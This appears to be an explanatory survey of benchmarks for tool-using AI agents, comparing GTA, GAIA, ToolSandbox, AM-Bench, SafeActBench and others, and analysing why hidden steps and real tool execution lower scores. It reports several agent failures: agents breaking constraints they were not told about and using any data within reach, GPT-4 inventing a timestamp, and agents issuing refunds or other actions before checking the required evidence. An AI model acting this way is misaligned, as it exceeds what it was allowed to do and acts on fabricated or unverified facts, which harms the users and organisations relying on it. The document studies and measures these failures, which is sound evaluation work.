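| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.2 | 56.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.2 | 50.6 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 23.2 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 14.1 | 14.9 | 25.1 |

The gap between 46.59% in 2024 and GPT-5's 60.9% is not a reliable measure of progress, because GPT-4o also rose from 41.52% in the 2024 run to 57.1% in the newer table. The model may have changed a little between the two runs, but most of its increase probably comes from the setup. Within the newer table, GPT-5 scores only 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o.

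The setups differ in at least three ways. The 2024 models worked from a text prompt and most couldn't process images, but the open models in the newer table are vision-language models, which can process the image directly. T3-Agent and TraceR1 also use a different toolbox, which the developers of T3-Agent built. And the controller writes code to call its tools, whereas the 2024 models filled in a ReAct template with a tool name and JSON arguments. Writing code may be easier for a model that is fluent in it, and Llama-3-8B's kinds of formatting error can't occur in the same form.

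The metrics have changed too. ToolAcc in the newer table covers both selecting tools and summarizing their results, so it differs from the 2024 ToolAcc. Liang and colleagues took most of the scores for other models from those models' own reports, so small differences are hard to interpret even within the table.

GPT-5's code ran 98.7% of the time (last column), but it got about 39% of the answers wrong. GPT-4o's results were similar. Malformed calls can therefore explain only a small part of these models' errors. The rest must come from misread results, faulty tools, calls that ran but did the wrong thing, or answers that the grader rejected.

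GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on GTA is surprisingly small. It is less than four points, while the same table shows a lead of about 26 points (59.3% to 33.4%) on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant questions that often involve documents and web searches. One possible reason is that many of GTA's remaining failures come from the tools or the references rather than the controller, so a better model would not prevent them. GTA's tasks are also shorter, so better planning helps less.

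Training on tool use helps small models in this setup. TraceR1, which starts from the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, predicts several steps, carries out only the first and then plans again from the result. The first stage of its training rewards the model for predicting sequences of actions that match recorded ones, without running any tools. In the second stage, the tools run the first predicted action, and the model is rewarded if the output is right. TraceR1 scored 50.2% on GTA with the first stage alone, and the second stage raised that to 56.7%, averaged over three runs. The training apparently needed to include the results of real calls, since a plausible plan can rely on a tool that doesn't exist or a result that never arrives.

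*ReGRPO* uses the same kind of setup and the same three metrics. Each model gets one attempt, and no second model checks its work. The paper's trained agent had the best results among the open controllers compared.

### Newer models in the original harness

Scores from the original ReAct harness can be compared more directly with the 2024 results. Zhang and colleagues used that harness in September 2026 to test seven small open models on 112 tasks with numerical answers. With all 14 tools available, Qwen3.5-9B got 40.18% right and Gemma 4 12B got 24.11%. None of the other five scored above 12%. With the shorter, fitted list of tools, Qwen3.5-9B reached 45.54%.

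These scores count only exact matches, which is a stricter rule than AnsAcc. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Even so, a 9-billion-parameter model got 40%, while the best open model of 2024, which was eight times larger, got an AnsAcc of 13.32%. The selection of tasks accounts for some of the difference, but it is large enough to suggest real progress in the original setup.

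It also shows that a GTA score means little without knowing the harness used. Qwen2.5-7B, which only reads text, scored 7.14% in this test, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can also process images, scored 44.2% in the table from Liang and colleagues. The gap doesn't measure the value of seeing the picture, because the tasks and grading differ as well as the models. Seen separately, though, the two scores could lead readers to opposite views of what a 7-billion-parameter model can do.

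Wang and colleagues keep their own leaderboard for the original tasks. They added DeepSeek-R1 and other models in March 2025, and GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and several large open models on 14 February 2026. Two months later, in *GTA-2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark with longer, open-ended workflows and wrote that frontier models score below 50% on the original tasks. That description alone doesn't make clear which models they mean. It fits GPT-4, whose 46.59% was the highest score of 2024. It might also fit GPT-5 in the original harness, although GPT-5 scored 60.9% elsewhere.

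GPT-5 dates from 2025, so we can't use its 60.9% score to predict how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They may well score higher, but how much higher depends partly on how many of the remaining failures a better controller could fix.

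## Why are tasks harder when the steps are not stated?

The GTA question about money spent on food leaves out the tools and their order, but its goal is clear and the photo of the bill contains the other information needed. A request to free up space on a phone leaves out which files the user needs to keep. The table lists five different things a request can leave out.

| Left out | Example | What the model has to work out |
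|---|---|---|
| That the task needs a tool | "Remind me this Friday" | It has to look up today's date |
| Which tool | "How much did I spend on food totally?" | The text reader will help and the object counter won't |
| The order | Circle the best-rated restaurant on a map | It has to read the ratings before it can place the circle |
| A precondition | Text a friend | The phone's cellular service is off and has to be on first |
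| What the user wants or forbids | "Delete old documents to free up space" | Active projects and files without a backup should stay |

A model can usually use reasoning or trial and error to work out which tools a task needs, their order and their preconditions. It can infer what the user wants only if it has some evidence, and otherwise it has to ask.

### The number of possible plans

GTA has 14 tools. If a solution takes three calls and can repeat tools, there are 14³ = 2,744 possible sequences, before counting arguments. With eight calls, the most that any GTA task takes, there are about 1.5 billion.

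Counting every possible sequence of tool calls greatly overstates the difficulty, because most sequences make no sense. A tool that changes an image's style can't help add up a bill, and a calculator is useless until the model has some numbers. With 14 tools there are 2,744 possible three-call sequences, but only 27 if just three of the tools are plausible. A model in a ReAct harness also picks one call at a time, after seeing the earlier results, so it makes three choices among 14 tools instead of one choice among 2,744 plans. More than one sequence can also lead to the right answer.

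Plan length predicts difficulty poorly, even in puzzles with exact rules. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on classic planning problems. With prompting alone, the models did as well on Logistics, which has the longest plans, as on Blocksworld. Gripper, whose plans are also long but repeat a simple pattern, was the second easiest.

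A long list of tools can also make a model give up. In one experiment in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), each task came with about 53 tools on average. About 13 belonged to its correct solutions, and the other 40 were decoys based on them. A standard agent failed 18 tasks. In 15 of these, it stopped early because it concluded that no available tool could complete the chain, even though all the necessary tools were on the list.

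### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier test of this kind, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to GTA. It has 466 questions that are simple for people but take many steps. Some come with a file, such as an image or a spreadsheet. Each question has one short answer, which software checks for a near-exact match with a reference answer. Unlike GTA, GAIA has no fixed set of tools.

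One question asks for the actual enrollment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* (a stomach bacterium) in acne patients from January to May 2018, "as listed on the NIH website." The person who wrote it took eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. The question doesn't state these steps, which included searching the site, opening the list of clinical trials, checking the dates and switching to a table view.

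Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels, based on the steps and tools that the annotators used:

- **Level 1** questions need at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- **Level 2** questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- **Level 3** questions can need any number of steps and tools.

The boundaries are loose. The acne question is in Level 1 despite its eight steps.

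The table compares the results at launch in November 2023 with two rows from the 2026 comparison by Liang and colleagues.

| | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 without tools, 2023 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4, 2023 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 2026 comparison | 47.1 | 31.4 | 11.5 |
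| GPT-5, 2026 comparison | 67.9 | 58.1 | 46.1 |

Overall, people scored 92% at launch and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) scored 15%. The 15% is generous because the researchers picked the plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 choose its own tools, did much worse. Having to choose tools may explain part of that gap, but Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were the cause.

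These launch scores are out of date. GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, reached 59.3% overall in the 2026 comparison. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) described GAIA and similar benchmarks as "increasingly saturated" among frontier models, which suggests that the best systems already scored well above 59.3%.

GPT-5's score falls by 22 points from Level 1 to Level 3 of GAIA, and GPT-4o's falls by 36. GPT-5's percentages fit groups of 53, 86 and 26 questions, so they probably come from GAIA's smaller public set. If so, GPT-5 got 12 of 26 Level 3 questions right, and three more correct answers would have matched its Level 2 score. But all nine other models in the comparison also did worse at each higher level, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

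The pattern doesn't show that unstated steps cause the difficulty, because other things also change between levels. Level 3 questions can involve more tools and took people 17.7 minutes on average, compared with 6.8 minutes for Level 1. They were also harder to write well. Only 47% of draft Level 3 questions passed validation, compared with 75% for Level 1, and some flawed questions may remain despite corrections.

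Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will complete ten steps in a row 60% of the time and fifteen steps 46% of the time. These calculated rates are close to GPT-5's scores on Levels 2 and 3, and the calculation would be the same if every question stated its steps.

GAIA's questions also leave little doubt about what the user wants. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would ask a vaguer question, and that they added details so that each question had only one correct answer.

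### Hidden preconditions

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, has 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools, with GPT-4o playing the user. Some of the tools work only if the simulated phone is in the right state. For example, sending a message requires cellular service, and turning on cellular service requires low battery mode to be off. The user just asks to send a message. The problem shows up only when the call returns a connection error, and the model then has to change the setting and try again.

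The grader checks for "milestones", the events that a correct solution has to contain. In the message task, the model has to turn on cellular service, look up the contact, and call the messaging tool, and the right text has to reach the right number. The first two steps can happen in either order, but both have to come before sending. Partial matches earn partial credit, so the scores below are average similarities out of 100, not success rates.

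| Model | One call | Several calls | Hidden precondition | Necessary tool withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.4 | 73.9 | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.1 | 66.2 | 84.5 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 76.8 |

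Most models did worse on tasks with hidden preconditions than on single-call tasks, but every model in the table did at least as well on hidden preconditions as on multi-call tasks overall. The categories overlap and contain different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Error messages likely helped by revealing the missing step. An unstated step seems much easier to find when skipping it produces an error than when skipping it produces a plausible wrong answer, as in GTA's egg-box task.

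GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on tasks with unstated steps than the smaller GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models tended to make several calls at once, even when one depended on another. For example, a model might turn on cellular service and send a message in the same reply, and the message could fail because the service wasn't on yet. When one precondition depended on another, models often lost track of the original problem and repeated the same error.

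### What the user left unsaid

Newer benchmarks leave part of the user's request unstated. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) has 108 tasks with deliberately vague instructions, but a model can work out what the user means without asking if it finds and reads files such as templates and earlier examples.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested less obvious expectations in 205 scenarios based on actions from Apple's Shortcuts app. In one example, a user asks to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, and a careful assistant might still let emergency contacts through. A language model simulates the phone and applies rules that the tested model can't see. To pass a scenario, the tested model has to meet all of its criteria, such as checking for a backup before deleting a file. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios.

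The model has to infer that it should check something the user never mentioned. The difficulty can't come mainly from a huge number of possible plans, because each scenario has only three to five apps or objects with two to four actions each, for a total of at most 20 actions.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had software revise scenarios until a strong model failed, and kept only those that at least one frontier model failed and at least one passed. The 48.3% therefore does not estimate how often models fail ordinary requests. The failures are still informative because reviewers checked that a user would reasonably expect each requirement.

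*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it has seven versions of each of its 48 computer tasks. One version is fully specified, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full request is for a line count of a file, the ambiguous version is for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal only names the file. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times each. A run succeeded if it completed the original task and obeyed all the original rules.

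| Version | Completed (%) | Obeyed the rules (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The underlying tasks are the same, so the missing information caused the drop. But agents could not have inferred some of it. A file's name, for example, doesn't reveal that the user wants a line count. The zero in the last row is also partly a result of the test's design, because the graders enforced restrictions that the request no longer mentioned, and the tools offered ways to break them. It shows that agents will use whatever data they can reach unless told not to, but it is weak evidence about their ability to plan.

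Scores on the fully specified tasks were also poor predictors of scores on the incomplete versions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models by average success rate across the six incomplete versions.

### What happens when the plan is supplied?

AM-Bench's full version states the goal, the inputs and the rules, but the agent still has to plan. To measure how much unstated steps lower scores, researchers need to give agents the same tasks with and without a plan.

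*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of stating the steps in simulated telephone support. The agent has to fix a customer's phone service, and the customer, played by another model, controls the phone. In one condition, the agent received the full sequence of tool calls that solves the problem, including the customer's actions. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both did better with this plan, and o4-mini improved more.

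Much of the difficulty also came from guiding another person through the steps. Letting the agent control the customer's phone itself, without giving it a plan, raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. A detailed workflow document slightly improved the ordinary runs but lowered scores when the agent already had the exact plan.

Adding a plan also makes the prompt longer, and the extra text could itself affect the result. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for this in τ²-Bench's retail tasks. Some runs got a handwritten plan, and others got shuffled words from the store's policy with the same word count and formatting as the plan.

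Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 points on the simpler ones. This difference is consistent with planning mattering more in longer tasks, but the split was exploratory and covered only 23 tasks.

The average gain also depends heavily on two of the four models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, while Kimi showed no gain. Without either DeepSeek or Qwen, the interval includes zero. No record shows what the plans' author knew when writing them, so the plans may contain hints that a model couldn't have worked out from the request.

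Qwen did about as well with a plan it wrote itself before starting as with the handwritten one. The handwritten plan may therefore have helped Qwen by getting it to plan ahead rather than by supplying missing information. The other three models did no better with their own plans than with the handwritten ones, and may have done worse.

Agents still failed many tasks when given a good plan. In a separate set of retail runs with six models, the success rate was 48.1% with the plan and 38.3% with the shuffled words. One reason, shown in *τ²-Bench*, is that an agent can know the steps and still fail to carry them out with a customer.

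*The Default Trap* (2026) tested plans that told the agent which information to look up first. In several groups of runs, the plans almost completely determined the first lookup but hardly changed the success rate. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 80.0% of retail tasks without a plan, 77.8% with one plan and 75.6% with the other. Across nine combinations of model and task type, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 19.4 percentage points to a gain of 8.3.

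None of these experiments used GTA's combination of images and perception tools. The nearest evidence from GTA itself is the test that shortened the list of tools to fit each type of task. This roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's score but added only about five points to the stronger Qwen3.5-9B's. A shorter list greatly narrows the choice of tools but doesn't provide the steps, and the shorter prompt may itself help. So the effect of unstated steps on GTA scores has not been isolated. A test could isolate it by adding the reference steps to each query and changing nothing else.

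### Asking when the answer is there, guessing when it isn't

A model given an incomplete request can err by asking the user for information it could have found, as GPT-4 did when it asked for details that were already in GTA's images. It can also err by making up information it had no way of knowing.

*ToolSandbox* tests whether models guess by withholding a tool that the task requires. In one case, the model had to calculate the time between two dates but had no way to find the current time. GPT-4 invented a timestamp, passed it to the time-difference tool and scored zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 22.3 on tasks of this kind, although it had the highest score on single calls. Mistral-7B scored 76.8, but mainly because it often failed to call any tools.

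Models also guessed when they could easily have asked the user. In another *ToolSandbox* task, a search returned several places that matched the user's description, and the model picked the first one without checking.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends on the harness as well as the model. In *AM-Bench*, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. The agents never got a reply, so an agent that asked a sensible question usually failed the task.

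Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies to the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that one question would get the user to supply everything missing. The gain for constraints was probably small because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has little reason to ask about it.

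Every GTA query is meant to be answerable from its images and tools, so GTA can only test whether a model asks unnecessary questions. A model that never asks questions would lose no points for that on GTA, but it would have to guess in tasks like *AM-Bench*'s line count.

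## Why are tasks harder when the tools really run?

A model can work out every step of a task and still fail to carry them out. Suppose a customer asks a company's assistant to refund a duplicate charge and confirm the refund by message. The model has to find the charge, verify that it is a duplicate, check that the rules allow a refund, issue the refund, and copy the refund number from the result into the message.

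*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce SafeActBench, which tests whether agents check the facts before they change anything. The benchmark's cases show several things that working tools add to a task.

### What execution adds

Some arguments don't exist until an earlier call has run. In one SafeActBench task, the agent sends a patient's specimen to a laboratory in five actions. Registering the specimen returns a custody number, which the agent needs to create the label. The label's number goes to the courier, the courier's dispatch number goes to the receiving desk, and the desk's acknowledgment number goes into a follow-up task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash copied all four values correctly. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up a set of citations named "cites_filtered_v3" but then tried to submit "cset_filtered_61", and the call failed.

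Tools can also fail without an error message. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to clean a dataset about doctors in different countries. The agent's code removed the rows with missing values and ran normally, but it left one of the resulting tables empty, and the agent's final answer was wrong.

Actions have side effects, so a failed run can leave work half done. In a SafeActBench case about a compliance report, Claude Opus 5 submitted the report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task. The system then blocked Claude from closing the filing because it hadn't looked up a legal rule the case required, but the other three actions had already taken effect.

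An early mistake also affects everything that follows. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study how agents cope with changed tools, describe the model as choosing its action at step t from the history so far:

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the tool's output. A wrong result at step 2 stays in the history, so the model may build on it at steps 3, 4 and 5.

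### How small errors add up

The calculation for GAIA's longer questions follows a general formula. If an agent gets each of n steps right with the same probability p, and one mistake fails the task, then:

success = pⁿ

The agent completes a four-step task 81% of the time with p = 0.95, but only 41% of the time with p = 0.80, so a 15-point difference on single steps becomes a 40-point difference on whole tasks. This may be one reason models with similar scores on BFCL's single calls are much further apart on its conversations.

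The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent with an 80% success rate per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, that rate rises to 90%, and its success rate on four-step tasks rises from 41% to 66%. Agents often recover in practice, as the failed calls inside correct BFCL turns showed.

It also assumes that every step is equally hard and that mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 60% of the steps right on the other half. It still averages 80% per step but completes 56% of four-step tasks, because all its mistakes fall in the hard half.

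Other effects can make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. *The Tool Decathlon* reports that all the models it tested had major weaknesses in handling long contexts and keeping track of tool errors. These weaknesses may lower p as a run gets longer. A wrong result that stays in the history could also make recovery less likely.

### SafeActBench

SafeActBench has 656 cases from six areas of work, such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Its tools run in a simulator, so no real money moves. The cases take five forms:

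- **Judging (86 cases):** The agent gets a proposed action and decides whether to allow, block or defer it.
- **Investigation (175 cases):** The agent has to look up the relevant facts and then correctly decide not to act.
- **One action (131 cases):** The agent has to establish all the necessary facts and then take exactly one correct action.
- **Chain (132 cases):** The agent has to take two or more actions in sequence, and later actions can depend on earlier results.
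- **Branching (132 cases):** Some actions depend on others, and the agent can take independent ones in any order.

In the last four forms, the agent sees the task and the tools but not the list of facts it has to establish. A one-action case requires between six and seven lookups on average, and each has to concern the right item. Reading that one charge is $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal.

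A deterministic evaluator, which applies fixed rules without a language model as judge, checks the record of each run. The agent passes a case only if it established the required facts before each action, chose the right tool and arguments, and used the actual results of earlier actions. To test the evaluator, human reviewers judged whether the evidence supported one action in each of 300 model runs. They disagreed with the evaluator in five runs.

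Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two harnesses. One was the product associated with the model, such as Claude Code for Claude, and the other was a shared ReAct harness built with Inspect, an evaluation toolkit. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and harness | Judging | Investigation | One action | Chain | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
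| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
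| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 |

Eight of the ten pairs scored above 90% on judging, but none scored above 62% on investigating and taking one action. Judging scores also poorly predict how well an agent will act. GLM-5.2 in ZCode tied with Claude Opus 5 for the best judging score but completed only 12.1% of the chains.

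The judging cases differ from the others, so Lin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test on the same 100 one-action cases. In the static version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and had to recognize that the action was valid. In the interactive version, it had to do the original task.

| Model and harness | Static accuracy (%) | Interactive success (%) |
|---|---|---|
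| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99 | 33 |

Easier cases can't explain the difference of 43 to 69 points. But the two versions differ in several ways: the interactive agent has to find the evidence, construct the action and satisfy stricter grading.

A second comparison removed some of these differences. It used 99 scenarios, split equally among actions the agent should allow, block or defer. Both versions supplied the proposed action, but the interactive agent still had to find the evidence. Agents were scored only on their decision, even if they hadn't looked up every required fact. Scores were now only 5 to 22 points higher in the static version for seven of the eight pairs with enough data, and GLM-5.2 in Inspect scored 10 points higher in the interactive version. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code made the right decision 94.9% of the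 time in the interactive version.

Finding evidence therefore doesn't usually lead these agents to the wrong decision when they already have a specific action to check. Much of the larger gap probably comes from the other changes, especially the rule that agents must find every required fact before acting. For example, an agent may refund the right charge without checking it first. SafeActBench fails that run, while a test of only the final account balance would pass it.

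### Where the runs broke

Most failures began before the agent had the facts it needed. In the investigation cases, agents stopped in 22% to 63% of runs before completing the required lookups, depending on the model and harness. In the one-action cases, when agents attempted an action, they did so before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of runs.

When an agent took its single action after gathering all the evidence, it usually succeeded. The success rate was 93% to 100% for nine of the ten pairs, and 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect. These rates may slightly overstate the agents' ability, since agents are more likely to gather all the evidence in easier cases. Even so, they suggest that these models have more trouble choosing when to act than writing the call.

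Some failures in the investigation cases are harmless. In one, a customer wanted a backdated refund but had no proof of cancellation. Claude Opus 5 completed both required lookups and issued no refund, but the evaluator failed the run because the model reported "block" instead of the expected "defer". A score of 63% on these cases therefore doesn't mean that the agent acted unsafely in the other 37%.

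Lin and colleagues also tested agents with missing evidence by making one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 one-action cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own harness, acted much less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in 47% to 54% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. Skipping the tool therefore can't explain the result, though the agents may not have queried the exact record or noticed that it was missing.

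Explicitly warning agents that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe made no reliable difference. Agents became more cautious when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek then acted in 6 of the 43 cases, compared with 23 when the requester made no such claim. Agents seem to react more to a claim that conflicts with what they can see than to a gap in the evidence.

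Another experiment added software that automatically collects and organizes records before the agent submits its actions. GLM-5.2's score in ZCode rose from 12.1% to 58.0% on chains and from 34.1% to 68.0% on branching tasks. Claude Opus 5's score in Claude Code hardly changed on chains (60.6% to 60.4%). Missing records seem to explain much of GLM's difficulty, although the software also changed how agents submitted their plans. Claude's remaining failures must have had other causes or involved records that the software didn't collect.

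### Do more actions make a task harder?

In SafeActBench, seven of the ten pairs did better on chains than on single actions, and seven did better on branching tasks than on single actions. If errors simply multiplied, the pairs should have done worse on both kinds of task. Both GLM-5.2 pairs did do much worse on chains.

A task's length includes lookups as well as actions. One-action cases require an average of 6.5 lookups and one action, or about 7.5 steps. Branching cases require an average of 5.9 lookups and 3.8 actions, or about 9.7 steps. Claude Opus 5's score of 60.3% on one-action cases in Claude Code implies a success rate of about 93% per step. At that rate, it should complete 52% of the branching cases, but it completed 65.9%. The same calculation predicts 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which completed 64.4%.

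One explanation is that lookups and actions aren't equally risky. If actions rarely fail once the agent has the facts, the score depends more on the number of lookups than on the number of actions. Counting only lookups gives predicted scores of 63% for Claude and 56% for GPT-5.6 on branching cases, which are closer to the real scores. Lookups may also succeed or fail together, since an agent that habitually checks everything will pass many of them, while one that acts too early will miss several.

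These results show that pⁿ, with one value of p for every kind of step, poorly describes how these agents fail. The cases differ in content as well as length, so extra actions could still be harmful.

### Tests on real services

SafeActBench is simulated, but several recent benchmarks run their tools on real services or on working copies of them. These tests mostly use text.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Toolathlon) covers 32 applications and more than 600 tools. Scripts check the files and records the agent leaves behind, including side effects. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. In June 2026, its developers released Toolathlon-Verified, a version with reviewed prompts, answers and checkers. Claude Opus 5 completed 80.6% of this version, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model. Runs averaged between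 20 and 26 turns.

The revisions make it hard to tell how much of the increase came from better models. But the pⁿ formula shows how a small improvement could produce a large increase. Over 25 turns, raising the success rate per turn from 96% to 99% raises the overall success rate from about 36% to about 78%.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has shorter tasks, with three to six tool calls each. Its 1,000 tasks use 220 tools on 36 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. In about a third of the tasks, the correct next step depends on an earlier result. Scale, which runs the leaderboard, hosts the real server software in containers (isolated environments it can reset) and fills the databases with fixed data. A language model grades the answer claim by claim, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit.

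In one MCP-Atlas task, the user asks for the abstract of a research paper, then for the start date and locality of their advertising campaign with the highest engagement. GLM 4.5 found the paper, searched a data collection that contained only information about a construction company, and told the user that it couldn't find the campaigns. GPT-5 found them in a Notion database, noticed that three had tied for the highest engagement, and gave the details of each.

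Agents often gave up early on MCP-Atlas. In Scale's breakdown of failed tasks, which seems to cover mostly older models, agents called no tools in 36% of failures and stopped partway in another 26%. In 14%, they passed wrong arguments or left arguments out. Agents on SafeActBench also often stopped or acted before they had enough information.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on MCP-Atlas, 62.3%. Two months later, Scale improved the grading model, let the harness retry after temporary tool errors and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 69.8%. Newer models score much higher, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 88.1%.

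AgentGym2 is less controlled. In its 437 tasks, agents have access to the whole internet and basic tools for browsing, searching, reading files and running code. Some tasks require agents to find an online service they haven't been told about and learn how to use it. Xi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and GPT-5 scored highest at 46.2%. Stronger current models would probably do better.

They also measured the effect of making agents find hidden information or the required tools themselves. On subsets of the tasks, they compared the normal version with an easier one that supplied them.

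| What the easier version supplied | Model | Easier version (%) | Normal version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hidden in files | GPT-5 | 61.7 | 49.6 |
| Information hidden in files | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| The required tools | GPT-5 | 53.6 | 46.8 |
| The required tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3 | 26.9 |

Scores fell by 12 to 15 points when models had to open files and find the relevant facts, and by six to seven points when they had to discover the tools. This is better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks because the underlying tasks are the same. But even with the information supplied, GPT-5 failed almost four in ten tasks, so finding information was only part of the difficulty.

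### Are real tools harder than simulated ones?

A test with simulated tools can be harder than one with real tools. AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, puts agents in a simulated company with 47 apps. An agent has to find the right functions, follow company policies, ignore planted distractions and make dozens of calls that depend on one another. A task counts only if all the required changes are right. In September 2026, Anthropic listed scores of 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same models score 87.2% and 81.8% on MCP-Atlas, which uses real servers.

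The simulated test is harder here because its tasks are longer and its grading is stricter. Length alone doesn't predict a score, though. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.8% on MCP-Atlas, which implies a success rate of about 97% per call if a typical task takes four or five calls. Its runs on Toolathlon-Verified averaged 23.5 turns, so at that rate per turn it would complete about 45% of the tasks, but it completed 80.6%. A turn isn't the same as a call, and many of the extra turns in a long run may be checks or repairs that don't all have to succeed.

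Simulated tools also have practical advantages. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTM* that a web search typically takes two to three seconds and that a service may allow only 100 searches a minute. These are serious limits for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error and can take millions of calls. The researchers instead use a small language model that imitates the output of more than 20,000 tools. They report that it is much faster than real tools and produces output of comparable quality when used to train agents.

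The simulator's training data includes four kinds of failed call, all caused by the caller: arguments of the wrong type, missing arguments, extra arguments and invalid values. A real service can also go offline, limit requests or return old data even when the call is correct. Simulated search results can also be plausible but false. Such results may be acceptable for teaching an agent to write calls and use the results, but they can't establish whether the agent would find the right fact on the real web.

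These studies don't run the same tasks with both real and simulated tools, so they can't measure how much difference real tools make. They suggest that task design matters more than whether the service is real. A simulation with hidden dependencies and permanent side effects can be harder than a few simple searches on real servers.
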